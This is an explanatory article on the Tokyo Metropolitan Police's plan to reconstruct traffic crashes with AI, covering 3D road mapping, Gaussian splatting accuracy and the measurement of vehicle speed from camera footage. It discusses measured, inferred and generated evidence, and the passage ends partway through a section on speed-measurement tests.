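# The Tokyo police plan to reconstruct traffic accidents with AI

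## What the Tokyo police plan and how they investigate crashes now

Tokyo's Metropolitan Police Department (MPD) plans to introduce a system that uses artificial intelligence to help reconstruct traffic accidents. Accident reconstruction means working out from physical traces, measurements and recordings how a collision happened, including where each vehicle and person was, how fast they were moving, and what the people involved could have seen. Police, prosecutors, courts and insurers rely on the results when they decide who was at fault. Officers in Tokyo now do much of this work on the road while holding back traffic, and the new system would let them do part of it on a screen instead.

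The news agency Jiji Press reported the plan on 4 November 2026, and Tuoi Tre News ran its English text the same day as *Tokyo police to introduce AI-based accident reconstruction system* (2026). The system would use AI to combine three-dimensional data on the crash site with footage of the crash from nearby security cameras, though Jiji did not report how. The three-dimensional data would come from an existing mobile mapping system, in which vehicles with cameras drive through the streets and record their surroundings.

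An investigator could then read vehicle speeds, distances and relative positions off the screen. The system would also simulate the collision from several viewpoints, including overhead, the driver's and a pedestrian's, which should make investigative reports and diagrams easier to prepare. Tests are due to start in June 2027 and full operation in January 2028.

The MPD has included the costs in its budget request for fiscal 2027, which begins in April 2027, but Tokyo's governor and assembly still have to settle the budget. Jiji gave no amount, and the published request may not reveal much more. The MPD's outline for the year before, *令和８年度予算要求概要* (2025), gives many projects a single line and no price. It puts accident investigation and traffic enforcement together at 10.6 billion yen, up from 9.3 billion, out of a total of 726 billion. The MPD's other AI work includes traffic signals, on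 trial since May 2026 according to News On Japan's *Tokyo to Introduce AI Traffic Signals*, and a generative AI tool for writing up consultations with the public, which the agency described in Jiji Press' *Tokyo Police to Use AI to Strengthen Anti-Stalking Measures* (2025). The outline seems to list this tool only as a "consultation support system (provisional name)", with no mention of AI.

### The inspection on the road

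Serious crashes can leave a scene that is hard to interpret. Akira Takahashi, who now heads the MPD's Traffic Investigation Division, went to the Ikebukuro district in April 2019 after a runaway car killed a woman and her daughter. In Jiji Press' *Investigator Recounts Probe of Ikebukuro Car Crash 7 Years On* (2026), he recalled the scene as unlike anything he had experienced.

After fatal accidents and hit-and-runs, the police inspect the scene. Officers restrict traffic, place the vehicles as they were at the time of the crash, and take measurements. They use these to produce an inspection report (*jikkyo kenbun chosho*) with diagrams and photographs, which can serve as evidence in a criminal case.

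The restrictions sometimes last two to three hours and cause congestion. In some cases the MPD sends more than 20 people, including traffic controllers. If both figures applied to one inspection, it would take at least 40 to 60 hours of staff time, excluding the time to write the report. Jiji didn't report averages or the yearly number of inspections, so we can't calculate how much the system might save overall.

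The photograph with Jiji's article shows an inspection on 22 December 2025, after a fatal hit-and-run in Adachi Ward. This was probably the crash on 24 November, when a man fled after a stolen car struck as many as 12 people (Global News, 2025). Investigators examined that scene the same day. If it is the same case, they returned four weeks later, and traffic was restricted again. A stored 3D model would be most obviously useful for such a return visit, because the kerbs and buildings have not moved.

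Placing the vehicles is the most important step. A tape measure can give the distance between two cars to the centimetre, but only between the positions where officers put them, and those positions are inferred from tyre marks, debris, damage, video or what people remember. The present method already involves a good deal of inference, so the AI system would not be introducing guesswork for the first time.

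Vehicle parts and road marks also remain at crash scenes less often now, according to the National Police Agency's 2019 handbook for traffic investigators, *ドライブレコーダー活用手引*. The agency attributed this to advances in car manufacturing and better roads. It expected crashes to become harder to prove and urged investigators to develop new methods.

Video fills some of that gap. The National Police Agency sent every prefectural force its first handbook on dashboard cameras in December 2008, when the devices were found mainly in commercial vehicles. Private drivers quickly adopted them after news coverage of a fatal dangerous-driving case on the Tomei Expressway in 2017, and the agency revised the handbook in 2019.

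Watanabe and Saji (2026) report in *Analysis of Traffic Accident Situations Using Drive Recorder Images* that police use dashcam recordings widely but still study them by eye, so estimating a vehicle's speed or the distance between two cars is slow and laborious. Many newer recorders have a satellite positioning receiver, but others lack one, and the receivers usually log positions too infrequently to follow a fast event closely. Software that estimated speeds and distances from video could therefore save the MPD desk work, even when officers still had to close the road.

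### The warning in Popular Science

On 5 November, the American magazine *Popular Science* published *Tokyo police consider using AI to reconstruct traffic accidents* (DeGeurin, 2026), which was based on the report in *The Japan Times* and gave the same inputs, outputs and dates. DeGeurin accepted that digital reconstruction could in theory reduce the need for inspections that close roads, but noted that details of how the system would work "remain sparse".

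The article then discusses the risks, "especially if they rely on generative AI tools". Generative AI uses patterns learned in training to produce new text, images or video, which can include false details that look as convincing as true ones. DeGeurin pointed to the trouble courts already have with inaccurate AI-written filings and police reports, AI-enhanced video and audio, and deepfakes. The line under the headline omits the condition about generative AI and mentions only "the risk of fabricated data", so a reader who stopped there would think the Tokyo system generates its evidence.

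No report of the plan has confirmed that. Jiji Press specified generative AI when it covered the consultation tool in 2025, but wrote only "AI" in the crash story. That is a hint at best, since wire stories are short and leave out details.

The functions in Jiji's report do not require generative AI either. Measuring a distance in a 3D model is geometry. Drawing the model from above or from a driver's seat is ordinary computer graphics, which flight simulators have used for decades. Software has to recognise objects to find a car in a video and follow it from frame to frame, but it can do so without creating new images. A developer would have a reason to add a generative model if the police wanted a smooth, lifelike film with no gaps. DeGeurin's warning is sound if the system uses generative AI, but the MPD has not said whether it does.

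The two articles also differ over how firm the plan is. DeGeurin's headline says the police "consider" using AI, and the article says they would "potentially" begin full operations in January 2028. The Jiji article carried by Tuoi Tre News says the MPD "plans to introduce" the system. Jiji's wording fits the facts better, because the police have already set a month for the first tests and requested funding. Some of DeGeurin's caution is still fair, because the budget is undecided and the trial could fail.

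DeGeurin also suggested that Tokyo's would be, "as far as we can tell", the first systematic use of AI reconstruction for traffic accidents. The only precedent in the article is from Pune, in western India, where police in 2024 reportedly considered an AI-enabled "digital reconstruction" of a drunk-driving crash that had killed two people. DeGeurin could not establish whether the Pune police ever built the reconstruction or used it in court. Even if they did, it would have been for a single prominent case rather than routine use.

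There are better candidates elsewhere. DJI Enterprise's *Accident Reconstruction with the Shenzhen Traffic Police* (2021) reports that 14 traffic police brigades in Shenzhen, in southern China, were already reconstructing collisions with drones and rapid 3D modelling. DJI makes the drones and is describing its own customer, but 14 brigades amount to systematic use if the number is right. In Japan, a service for insurers described in Fujitsu's *Improving the efficiency of accident response operations* automatically works out the path and speed of both vehicles from dashcam video.

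Police had already adopted 3D crash scenes, and insurers had been offered automatic speed analysis, before Tokyo announced its plan. The Tokyo police may be the first force to combine the two with security camera footage for everyday investigations. DeGeurin's claim is defensible in that narrow sense, but not if it implies that the methods are untried.

### Measured, inferred and generated elements

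An AI reconstruction will mix measured, inferred and generated elements, and it is hard to discuss whether it fabricates anything without distinguishing them. A measured element comes straight from a record. An inferred element is calculated from records under assumptions that the investigator can state. A generated element comes from a generative model, and no record of that detail exists.

Suppose a security camera films a car passing two lamp posts that are 20 metres apart in the 3D model. The car is level with the first post in one frame and with the second 12 frames later. Both the distance and the frame count are measured. If the camera recorded 10 frames a second, the car took 1.2 seconds to travel between the posts, so its average speed was 20 ÷ 1.2 = 16.7 metres per second, or 60 km/h.

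No instrument recorded the speed, so it is inferred, partly from the frame rate. If the camera had stored only nine frames a second, the same 12 frames would cover 1.33 seconds and the speed would come out at 54 km/h. The two versions would look alike on screen. An investigator who knows about the problem can check the camera's clock, repeat the calculation with other values and report a range instead of a single number.

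Suppose a parked van hides the last few metres before the pedestrian crossing, so no frame shows whether the driver braked. The investigator can leave the gap visible, or assume the car continued at 60 km/h and state that assumption, so the car's motion there is still inferred. A generative video model would fill the gap with something plausible. It might show the brake lights coming on, because cars in its training videos usually brake for pedestrians. Those brake lights would be generated, and they would bear directly on whether the driver was at fault.

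A generated detail, such as the driver braking, may well be true, but nobody can check it against a record, and it looks no different from the measured kerb beside it. Inferred elements can also be wrong, even though no generative model produced them. A wrong frame rate, for example, can do more damage in a case than an invented tree in the background.

The outputs that Jiji reported fall out roughly as follows.

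| Reported output | What it would draw on | Kind of element |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between fixed objects | The mapping vehicle's recording | Measured |
| Vehicle speed | Footage, the 3D model and the camera's frame rate | Inferred |
| Positions of vehicles and people | Footage matched to the 3D model | Inferred |
| View from overhead | The recorded road, with the calculated movements drawn on it | Measured and inferred |
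| View of the driver or pedestrian | The same material, plus an assumed eye position | Measured and inferred; generated if a model fills the gaps |

Most of what matters in a criminal case is in the inferred rows. Fujitsu's *Reproducing the movements of people and vehicles in real-time 3D space* describes a technology of this type, which turns camera footage into a moving 3D scene and calculates where each figure stands. The press reports don't connect Fujitsu with the Tokyo plan, but the example gives an idea of how complete a scene can look when all its moving parts are estimates.

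### What the police have not disclosed

Jiji did not name a supplier or specify the type of AI. It also reported no accuracy target, so it is unclear what result in the 2027 trial would count as a failure. The published description would fit a system that estimates speeds to within 2 km/h as well as one that can be off by 15 km/h.

It is also unclear which crashes the new system would cover. Jiji mentioned fatal accidents and hit-and-runs when describing current inspections, but did not say whether the system would handle the same cases. Some crashes happen out of view of any security camera, and for those the system would have a road model but no footage to add to it.

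Dashcams could help there, but the reports differ on whether the plan includes them. According to *Künstliche Intelligenz soll in Japan Unfallhergänge aufklären* (Ziegler, 2026), an article on a German site for news from Japan, the AI will compare the 3D models with footage from surrounding surveillance cameras and from dashcams. Jiji's English text mentions only security cameras. Ziegler's version is plausible, given how long Japanese police have collected dashcam video, but Jiji's report does not support it. Including dashcams would make a considerable technical difference, because a security camera normally stays in place and technicians can work out its position once, whereas a dashcam moves with the car and the software has to find its position again for every frame.

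Nobody has reported who would check the output or whether a second investigator would repeat the measurements. Japan has no rules written specifically for police AI. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI integration in Japan's law enforcement* (2026) lists a general framework law and non-binding guidelines, though criminal procedure law may also apply. For now, the MPD can largely design its own checks.

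Jiji describes the mobile mapping system as "existing", which could mean that the MPD will send a vehicle with mapping technology already on the market to each crash scene, or that it will use street data recorded months or years earlier. With older data, officers might not need to close the road to map it, but the model would not include tyre marks or debris from the crash, or a van parked in front of the crossing that day.

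## Building a three-dimensional model of the road

Whether the MPD scans a street before or after a crash, the result will probably be a point cloud, a set of millions of points that describe the surfaces of the road, kerbs, poles and buildings. Each point has three coordinates and usually a colour. An investigator can click on any two points and read off the distance between them, even if nobody measured it at the scene.

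In Taiwan, 李, 蔡 and 王 argue in *應用 3D 掃描與虛擬實境技術於交通事故現場重建初探* that flat plans and photographs can lose key evidence, because most traces of a crash come from contact between objects in three dimensions. A prosecutor or judge who takes over the case may then be unable to decide it.

*3D地図による事故態様の再現* (Niwa, 2023), a set of slides for a lawyers' study group in Aichi Prefecture, lists shorter road closures, no surveying on site and the chance to redo a measurement later as practical benefits of 3D maps. Safety is another benefit, as one of the people involved in an accident was seriously injured during a later inspection in Ina, Nagano Prefecture, on 31 March 2023. The slides also mention October 2022 press reports that the Osaka police had a method for recreating scenes on a 3D map, so Tokyo's is not the first Japanese force to try the idea.

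### How a mapping vehicle measures a street

A mobile mapping system must first locate its own vehicle. A satellite receiver measures the vehicle's position at short intervals, and an inertial unit records its turns and jolts in between. Software combines these measurements into a trajectory, which gives the vehicle's position and orientation at each moment of the drive.

Many systems also carry a laser scanner, which sends out pulses of light and times their return. Light takes about 67 nanoseconds to reach a wall ten metres away and come back, so a timing error of a tenth of a nanosecond changes the distance by 1.5 centimetres. The software then calculates where the pulse struck:

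p = x + R(a + r·u)

Here x is the vehicle's position at that instant, R is its orientation, a is the offset from the vehicle's reference point to the scanner, r is the distance the laser measured and u is the direction of the pulse. Every point therefore includes errors from both the trajectory and the laser. Even with a perfect laser, an orientation error of a tenth of a degree shifts a lamp post 20 metres away by 3.5 centimetres.

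Jiji's text, as carried by Tuoi Tre News, mentions cameras on the vehicles but no lasers. Cameras can do the job by photogrammetry, which means calculating positions from overlapping photographs. Software finds the same kerb corner in two pictures from different places, and the two lines of sight cross where the corner is. The error in the distance to the corner is roughly

error = Z² × e ÷ (B × f)

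where Z is the distance to the corner, e is the software's error in locating it in the picture, B is the distance between the two camera positions and f is the focal length, with e and f in pixels. Suppose the cameras are 1 metre apart, the focal length is 2,000 pixels and the software is half a pixel out. The error is then 2.5 centimetres at ten metres but 22.5 centimetres at 30 metres. More photographs bring it down, but a vehicle with only cameras would still measure the kerb beside it much better than the far side of a wide junction.

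A vehicle may pass the same junction several times, and the point clouds from different passes never line up exactly. Software finds surfaces that appear in both clouds and shifts the clouds until those surfaces coincide. Misalignment can make a kerb appear twice, a few centimetres apart, which is easy to see. It can also put a slight bend in a long, straight street, which is harder to spot.

The cloud also needs the right scale. Laser scanners measure distances in metres, but photographs alone have no scale. A model village and a real one can produce identical pictures. For photographs, the software has to work out the scale from the satellite positions, the known spacing of the cameras or an object of known length.

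Surveyors then test the point cloud against points they have measured separately, such as the corners of painted lines. They can use some of these as control points to align the cloud and reserve others as check points. Only the check points test the cloud's accuracy, because the software has already fitted it to the control points.

Japan's standard rules for public surveys allow a standard deviation of 25 centimetres in horizontal position for digital maps at the 1:500 level. Mobile mapping is often much more accurate, with errors of a few centimetres where satellite reception is good. But the many tall buildings in central Tokyo block and reflect the signals.

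For most questions about a crash, the distances within the scene matter more than its position on the map. If the map places a whole junction 25 centimetres too far north, every distance inside it is still right. Even independent errors in the positions of objects may have little effect on a speed estimate. In the earlier example, two lamp posts 20 metres apart gave a speed of 60 km/h. If each post's position had a typical error of 25 centimetres along the road, the distance between them would typically be out by 35 centimetres, or 1.8%. That would change the speed by about 1 km/h, compared with 6 km/h for the wrong frame rate.

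An error of 25 centimetres could matter a great deal, however, if the dispute is about which car crossed the centre line.

### Laser scanners and photographs at the scene

A fixed laser scanner turns through a full circle on a tripod, so its measurements have no added error from a vehicle's movement. Daudigny and Grussenmeyer (2024), in *A dataset to test AI on forensic scenes*, used one to record 57 mock crime and accident scenes in Lausanne. Each colour scan took 3 minutes 27 seconds and captured 42.8 million points.

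The paper gives the accuracy as "6mm/10m", but this is probably the spacing between points. If 42.8 million points lay evenly on a sphere with a radius of ten metres, they would be about 5 millimetres apart. The error in a single distance measurement is separate and is usually a few millimetres at most.

The spacing is wider on the road surface because the beam meets it at a shallow angle. With a scanner 1.7 metres above the road and 6-millimetre spacing at ten metres, the rows of points on the asphalt would be about 4 centimetres apart at ten metres and 14 centimetres apart at 20 metres. The Lausanne scenes measured no more than ten metres by ten, but a car braking hard from 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop even on a dry road. Officers would therefore have to move the scanner and repeat the scan, which would also fill in the areas behind parked vehicles. Scanning from eight positions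 would take about 28 minutes, plus setup time.

Police in Kyoto already use a 3D laser measuring and drawing system in traffic accident cases. *三次元レーザー計測図化システムの運用について* (Kyoto Prefectural Police, 2022) sets rules for using it, including when to send out the scanner.

Photogrammetry needs only an ordinary camera, and officers can reopen the road once they have enough pictures. Railway investigators are interested in it for much the same reasons as the police. Minoura, Tanaka and Konno studied the method in *Examination of Applicability of SfM-MVS Technology to Railway Derailment Accident Investigation* (2022) because investigators needed to work faster at the scene, preserve its condition and share information afterwards.

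Daudigny and Grussenmeyer tried photogrammetry first but abandoned it for a laser. Photogrammetry required many photographs with consistent overlap, and plain walls had few features for the software to match. A worn road surface has more texture than a painted wall, but water and headlights produce reflections that move with the camera, so the software can easily match the wrong points.

### Gaussian splatting

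Gaussian splatting starts from the same kind of overlapping photographs but represents the scene as millions of soft, coloured blobs. Each blob has a position, size, direction, colour and transparency. Software draws the scene as it would look from one of the camera positions, compares the drawing with the photograph taken there and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. After thousands of rounds, the drawings closely match the photographs, and the software can also draw the scene from places where no camera stood.

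The basic method fits the blobs only to photographs of the scene, so it does not add details learned from other streets, as a generative model would. Some newer versions do add a generative model to improve areas that are poorly reconstructed.

In *Accuracy of three-dimensional Gaussian Splatting for virtual crime scene reconstruction*, Cho and Woo (2026) tested how well such a model preserves distances. Working with the Seoul Metropolitan Police Agency, they photographed and filmed a mock crime scene in a flat, with a dummy on the floor beside an overturned table. Recording the scene from three camera heights took 18 minutes. The software then took 47 minutes to build a model from the photographs, or 4 hours 14 minutes from the video.

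Cho and Woo scaled the model to a TV stand of known size, fitted virtual boxes around 13 other objects and compared the boxes' dimensions with those of the real objects. The average error was 3.58 millimetres in width, 1.73 in length and 3.1 in height, which is about as accurate as a tape measure.

Some individual errors were larger than the averages. For the height of large objects, the root mean square error, which gives more weight to big errors, was 10.1 millimetres. The largest single error must be at least that big, so at least one object's height was out by more than a centimetre.

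The model also included a chair and a pair of shoes in adjoining areas that the camera had not targeted. Four measurements of these objects had an average error of 6.25 millimetres, which the paper cites as confirmation that the method is robust at the edges of a scene. However, if the errors were in whole millimetres, the published figures are consistent only with one error of 20 millimetres, one of 5 millimetres and two of zero. In any case, four measurements are too few to show robustness.

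The abstract also slightly overstates the accuracy of the pilot test. It gives average errors of 0.25 to 0.65 millimetres but omits the 1.25-millimetre error for length. The height average appears to include the box used to set the scale, whose error was zero by design.

Cho and Woo had to enlarge the main model by 5,180% in one direction but by 5,076% and 5,066% in the other two. A model without distortion would need the same factor in every direction. If an investigator had used a single factor, a distance of 20 metres could have been wrong by as much as 45 centimetres. Correcting each direction separately worked in the apartment, but one reference object the size of a TV stand may not be enough for a street.

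It is also unclear how the errors grow with distance. Measurements of the large objects in Seoul were off by between 0.45% and 0.95% on average. If the same percentages applied on a road, a distance of 20 metres would be off by 9 to 19 centimetres. If the errors instead stayed the same in millimetres, they would be negligible. Cho and Woo call for tests outdoors, where the light varies.

A crash scene would probably be harder to model this way than a flat, because cars have a lot of glass and glossy paint. In Seoul, reflections from the glass walls scattered blobs through the model and blurred some of the bloodstains. Cho and Woo recommend using the model for the general layout and large objects, and ordinary forensic photographs for small traces.

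Darkness also makes reconstruction harder. *Impact of Camera Settings on 3D Reconstruction Quality* (2024) describes tests in a meeting room, where each recording took five to six minutes. The best results came with a low light sensitivity (ISO 200), an exposure of 1/60 of a second and an aperture of f/3.5. On a dark street, those settings would give very dark pictures unless officers brought lamps. Raising the sensitivity would brighten the pictures but add noise, and a longer exposure would add blur. The settings are useful advice for photographers, but the study only rated noise, detail and brightness from 1 to 5. It did not compare distances, so it does not show whether the resulting models are accurate.

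| Method | Time on the road | Typical error | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile mapping | 18 seconds to drive 200 metres at 40 km/h | A few centimetres with good satellite reception | Position drifts between tall buildings |
| Fixed laser scanner | About 3.5 minutes per position, plus setting up | A few millimetres | Empty areas behind vehicles; sparse points on distant asphalt |
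| Photogrammetry | Minutes, depending on the number of photographs | Centimetres at ten metres, growing with the square of the distance | Holes or warped surfaces where the scene is plain, wet or dark |
| Gaussian splatting | 18 minutes for the flat in Seoul | 1.7 to 3.6 millimetres indoors; unknown for a road | Scattered blobs on glass and glossy paint; blurred edges |

For a fatal crash, a fixed scanner is probably the safest choice of the four, because it needs neither satellite reception nor a reference object to get the scale right. Mobile mapping would save far more time on the road, especially if the vehicle had mapped the road before the crash.

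### What an earlier scan leaves out

A scan made before the crash shows the kerbs, lane markings, signs and buildings, but not the tyre marks, the debris, the resting positions of the vehicles or any roadworks that began after the mapping vehicle passed.

Suppose barriers had closed one of two lanes on the day of the crash. A model from six months earlier would show both lanes open, and a simulated view from the driver's seat would show a clear road where the real driver had a row of barriers ahead. Nothing in the picture would look wrong, so the simulation would mislead the court even if the kerbs were accurate to the centimetre.

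Officers would still have to record where each vehicle and person came to rest, where every tyre mark began and ended, and how the debris lay. They would also need to record the street lighting, whether the road was wet, and any parked vehicles, barriers or temporary signs that could have blocked someone's view. Most of this has to be recorded promptly. Daudigny and Grussenmeyer point out that rain and wind can remove or shift traces outdoors, and that nobody can go back for what the first record missed.

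To place the new evidence in the old model, officers need to photograph or scan it together with fixed features, such as a drain cover, the corner of a crossing and the foot of a lamp post, which software can use to line up the two records. Technicians can later use the same features to work out where a security camera was and which way it pointed. Officers could also measure a few distances on the day to check whether anyone had repainted the crossing or moved a kerb since the scan.

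Software can compare an old scan with a new one and highlight anything that stands more than, say, 5 centimetres from the old surface. A bumper or a barrier would show up, but a tyre mark has almost no height, so only a comparison of colour or brightness could find it. This is likely to be difficult, since the edges of the stains in the Seoul test blurred into the background. A few millimetres of blur make no difference to a skid mark ten metres long, but the faint beginning of the mark, where the driver started to brake, might disappear.

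A scan after the crash can include all of this only if it is made before officers move the vehicles and clear the road. A scan made a week later would show none of the crash. The inspection report should therefore give the time of each scan and state what officers had already moved.

One advantage of old scans is that, as Niwa notes, a 3D record preserves the scene even if the road later changes. If the city rebuilds a junction before the trial, the stored model may be the best evidence of its former layout.

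### Surfaces that nobody measured

A point cloud breaks up into separate dots when an investigator zooms in, so software often joins neighbouring points into a continuous surface. It can also extend the surface across gaps where points are missing. If a van was parked at the kerb during the scan, the software might show smooth asphalt where the van hid a pothole.

The software fills the patch by interpolation, which means estimating missing values from those around them. The patch is an inferred element because it depends on the assumption that the road continues smoothly. Once the software has added colour and texture, the patch may look just like the measured road beside it.

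Gaussian splatting hides gaps in another way, because large, soft blobs can spread into areas that few photographs cover. Cho and Woo manually deleted stray blobs before taking measurements, which made sense in a study. In a criminal case, however, a small piece of debris might look like a stray blob, so the police would need to keep the unedited model and a list of everything they removed.

The simplest way to show a gap is to leave it blank. Software can also colour each part of the surface by its distance from the nearest measured point, for example green within 2 centimetres, yellow up to 10 and grey hatching beyond that. For models built from photographs, it can show how many pictures covered each area. The measuring tool should warn investigators when they click on an interpolated patch, and the hatching should stay in any picture used in the inspection report.

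Niwa also wants the police to attach a specification or technical requirements to show that the map reproduces the scene accurately. For an earlier scan, this could include the date, the check points and their errors, and the settings used to fill holes. Another expert could then test the model instead of judging it by its appearance.

### The Munich project

Police in southern Germany already use 3D models for more than measuring distances. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026) announced on 15 July that it and the Bavarian State Criminal Police Office are developing virtual crime scenes that investigators can search.

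The Bavarian police already build 3D models of crime scenes from hundreds or thousands of photographs. The research team has developed software that finds photographs that add no new information, so the computer has less to process. It has also developed methods for automatically recognising objects in the models. The state criminal police of Bavaria and Hesse will now gradually introduce these methods into their work.

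Other parts of the project are still goals. Investigators should eventually be able to ask "How many knives are in the room?" and see the knives highlighted in the model. The researchers also want to combine many types of evidence in one virtual scene, and patrol officers might one day record scenes with their smartphones. The collaboration runs until the end of 2028.

TUM gave no error rates and did not mention traffic accidents, so the project is weak evidence of how well object recognition would work on a road. A program may miss black plastic on wet asphalt even if it can find a knife on a kitchen floor.

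The team is working on a function that calculates whether people could see one another from particular positions, which would be directly useful after a crash. The software draws a straight line from the driver's eyes to the pedestrian and checks whether any surface in the model blocks it. If a parked van blocked the view on the day of the crash but the model comes from an earlier scan without the van, the software will wrongly calculate that the driver had a clear view.

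## Measuring speed and position from camera footage

To add moving cars to a 3D model of a road, an investigator has to work out where each car was in successive video frames and when the camera took those frames. Dividing the distance a car moved by the time between frames gives its speed, as in the earlier example of the two lamp posts.

Japanese police have measured speed and position from camera footage by hand for years. Officers of the Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department (MPD) and an image analyst from its Traffic Investigation Division helped the National Police Agency write its 2019 dashcam handbook, which explains how to calculate speed from video. The MPD can therefore compare any new software with a method its staff know well.

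### The file and its clock

Investigators first need to get the original recording before the device erases it. A typical private dashcam holds two to four hours of video and then records over the oldest part. In the handbook, the National Police Agency tells officers to copy a seized memory card promptly, in case the analysis damages the card, and to name the recorder and the playback software in their report.

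Security camera recorders often store more than one version of the same scene. In *ForeSpeed*, Iuliani, Sawyer and colleagues (2025) exported video from several consumer systems, one of which kept both a full HD file at 15 frames a second and a smaller file at 5. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 0.9 metres between frames in the larger file and 2.8 metres in the smaller one, so an officer who copies only the smaller file loses two out of every three recorded positions.

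Investigators can calculate the right speed even if a recorder's clock is several minutes wrong, because the only timing they need is the interval between frames. The time of day matters when they compare the video with a traffic signal's cycle or with a second camera. The agency corrects for the clock error by filming a radio-controlled clock with the dashcam, or recording an audible time signal, and noting the difference.

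The timestamps stored with each frame in the video file are usually the best source for the time between frames. Dividing the length of the clip by the number of frames gives only an average. Converting the file to another format can destroy the original timestamps.

### From pixels to metres

Camera calibration means working out a camera's position, direction and lens distortion so that software can turn pixels into distances. Security cameras often have wide-angle lenses, which make straight kerbs look curved. A technician marks a line that should be straight, and the software adjusts its correction until the line looks straight.

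The next step is to match the picture to points on the road whose positions are known, such as the corners of a painted crossing. If the road is flat, a single formula converts every pixel on it:

w · (X, Y, 1) = H · (u, v, 1)

Here u and v are the pixel's coordinates, X and Y are the position on the road in metres, and H is a grid of nine numbers called a homography. The factor w divides out at the end. Scaling all of H by the same factor doesn't change the result, so only eight of its numbers are unknown. Each matched point gives two equations, so four points are enough if no three of them lie on one line.

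Four points will always fit exactly, even if the technician clicked on the wrong corner, so the match needs check points, as the road model does. If a drain cover not used in the fit lands 30 centimetres from its position in the point cloud, either the match or the road model is wrong.

The formula works only for points on the road surface, so investigators mark the places where the tyres touch it. A bumper is higher, and the line of sight from the camera passes through it and reaches the road further away. If the camera is at height c and the bumper at height h, the software overestimates every distance the bumper travels by a factor of

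c ÷ (c − h)

With a camera 4 metres up and a bumper half a metre above the road, the factor is 4 ÷ 3.5, or 1.14. A car doing 50 km/h would appear to be doing 57.

The National Police Agency's handbook follows the same principle. Officers compare the tyres with road markings, choose two places they can identify exactly and measure the distance between them at the scene. To find the speed of the car carrying the dashcam, they can note when each of two painted lines reaches the corner of its bonnet, which stays still in the picture.

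Where the road has no convenient markings, officers park a car with the same dashcam at the scene and move it until the view matches the original frame. They then move a stand-in for the suspect's car until it appears where the suspect's car did in that frame. *Car Speed From CCTV Images* (Hoogeboom and Alberink, 2009) describes a similar procedure at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, where several operators repeated the positioning to measure how much their results differed. With a calibrated camera and a good model of the road, officers could do the same matching on a screen.

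Britain's Forensic Capability Network (FCN), which supports police forensic units, has published a model report, *Forensic Result Report*, that uses a laser scan in this way. In the report, a car passes behind a lamp post on the central reservation shortly before it hits a pedestrian. The investigator needs to know where on the carriageway the car was when it passed behind the post. In a longer model statement, FCN shows the solution as a line through the point cloud, from the camera past the lamp post to the road.

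That line alone does not determine the car's position, because a car in either lane would have lined up with the same post. The investigator worked out the position by noticing that the car was straddling the line between the lanes. If another vehicle had hidden the car's wheels, the investigator would have had to assume a lane, and the calculated distance would have depended on that assumption.

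Distance from the camera also matters. For a camera that points almost horizontally, one pixel covers roughly

D² ÷ (c × f)

metres along the road, where D is the distance to the car, c is the camera's height and f is the focal length in pixels. With a height of 4 metres and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one pixel covers 2.5 centimetres at a distance of ten metres but 40 centimetres at 40 metres. A tyre that is easy to place in the foreground may be impossible to place at the far end of the street.

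### Speed and its range

The basic formula is

v = d ÷ t

where d is the distance in metres, t the time in seconds and v the speed in metres per second. Multiplying by 3.6 gives km/h. In one of the handbook's examples, a vehicle covers 10 metres in 0.34 seconds, and the National Police Agency calculates 105.8 km/h.

The agency tells officers to watch for measurement errors, but this example gives a single speed with no range. Small mistakes have large effects over such a short time. If the video ran at 30 frames a second and an officer chose a final frame one too early, the true time would be 0.37 seconds and the true speed about 96 km/h.

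Iuliani and colleagues use a formula that turns errors in distance and time into a range:

relative speed error = distance error ÷ d + 2 × timing error ÷ t

The timing error counts twice because the first and last frames each have one. Suppose a car covers 12.0 metres in 1.0 second, which is 43.2 km/h. The investigator may have misjudged the distance by up to 0.6 metres, and each timestamp may be off by 5 milliseconds. The distance adds 0.6 ÷ 12.0, or 5%, to the error in the speed, and the timing adds 2 × 0.005 ÷ 1.0, or 1%. The total error is 6% of 43.2, or 2.6 km/h, so the speed was between 40.6 and 45.8 km/h.

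Adding the errors gives a cautious estimate, because it assumes that they all shift the result in the same direction. If they are independent, the square root of the sum of their squares gives about ±2.2 km/h. Either way, nearly all the uncertainty in this example comes from the distance, so a more accurate clock would hardly reduce it.

A longer path makes the range narrower, since the same 0.6 metres is a smaller share of the distance. But the result is an average speed, which can hide braking. A driver who sees a danger and brakes hard from 60 km/h, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, is down to 38 km/h after 12 metres. The average over those 12 metres is 49 km/h.

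The FCN's model case has a mild form of this problem. The investigator measured an average of 64 mph (103 km/h) over 51.8 metres, which the summary describes as immediately before the collision point. However, according to a caption, the stretch starts about 63 metres from the impact. The measurement therefore leaves out the last 11 metres or so, where a driver would be most likely to brake.

### Misread frame rates

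In *ForeSpeed*, one recorder ran at 14 frames a second and another at 15. Confusing the two rates would change the calculated speed. Suppose the car in the example above covers its 12.0 metres in 14 frame intervals. At 14 frames a second, that takes 1.0 second. An investigator who assumes 15 frames a second will calculate 0.933 seconds and a speed of 46.3 km/h, which is 7% too high.

The usual error range does not cover a clock that the investigator has misread throughout, because the formula allows only for small inaccuracies in timestamps. With the same allowances for distance and timing, the investigator would report a range of 43.5 to 49.1 km/h, just above the true speed of 43.2. A longer path would not help, because the 7% error applies to every interval.

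Frames can also be unevenly spaced. The camera in FCN's model case recorded an average of 15 frames a second, but the intervals between frames followed a repeating pattern of 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04 seconds. An investigator who measured speed over a single interval and assumed it lasted 0.067 seconds would get a result 20% too high for a 0.08-second interval or 40% too low for a 0.04-second one. The measurement in the model case covered 27 intervals, or nine full patterns, so it spanned exactly 1.8 seconds regardless of where in the pattern it began.

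The investigator in the model case established the pattern by filming two calibrated timers with the same camera and exporting the test footage in the same format as the crash footage. The MPD could make this simple check for any security camera still in place. It should do so soon after a crash, because the owner may replace the recorder or change its settings.

The FCN's example gives the speed as 64 mph, plus or minus 0.65 mph. That margin covers only an error of about half a metre in the distance, because the investigator considered the timing error insignificant. Allowing for the 5 milliseconds at each end that Iuliani and colleagues use would have added another 0.36 mph to the margin. This would rarely change a verdict, but it shows that the range depends on which errors the investigator includes.

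### Tests of manual measurement

*ForeSpeed* describes one of the few tests that used the kind of cameras that film real crashes. Iuliani and colleagues mounted six cameras on a wooden platform and drove a Ford pickup past them at about 30 mph (48 km/h). They checked its speed with a satellite positioning app and with the speedometer, which they had validated with a laser. The truck drove across the view, nearly parallel to the image plane, in one set-up and towards or away from the cameras in the other.

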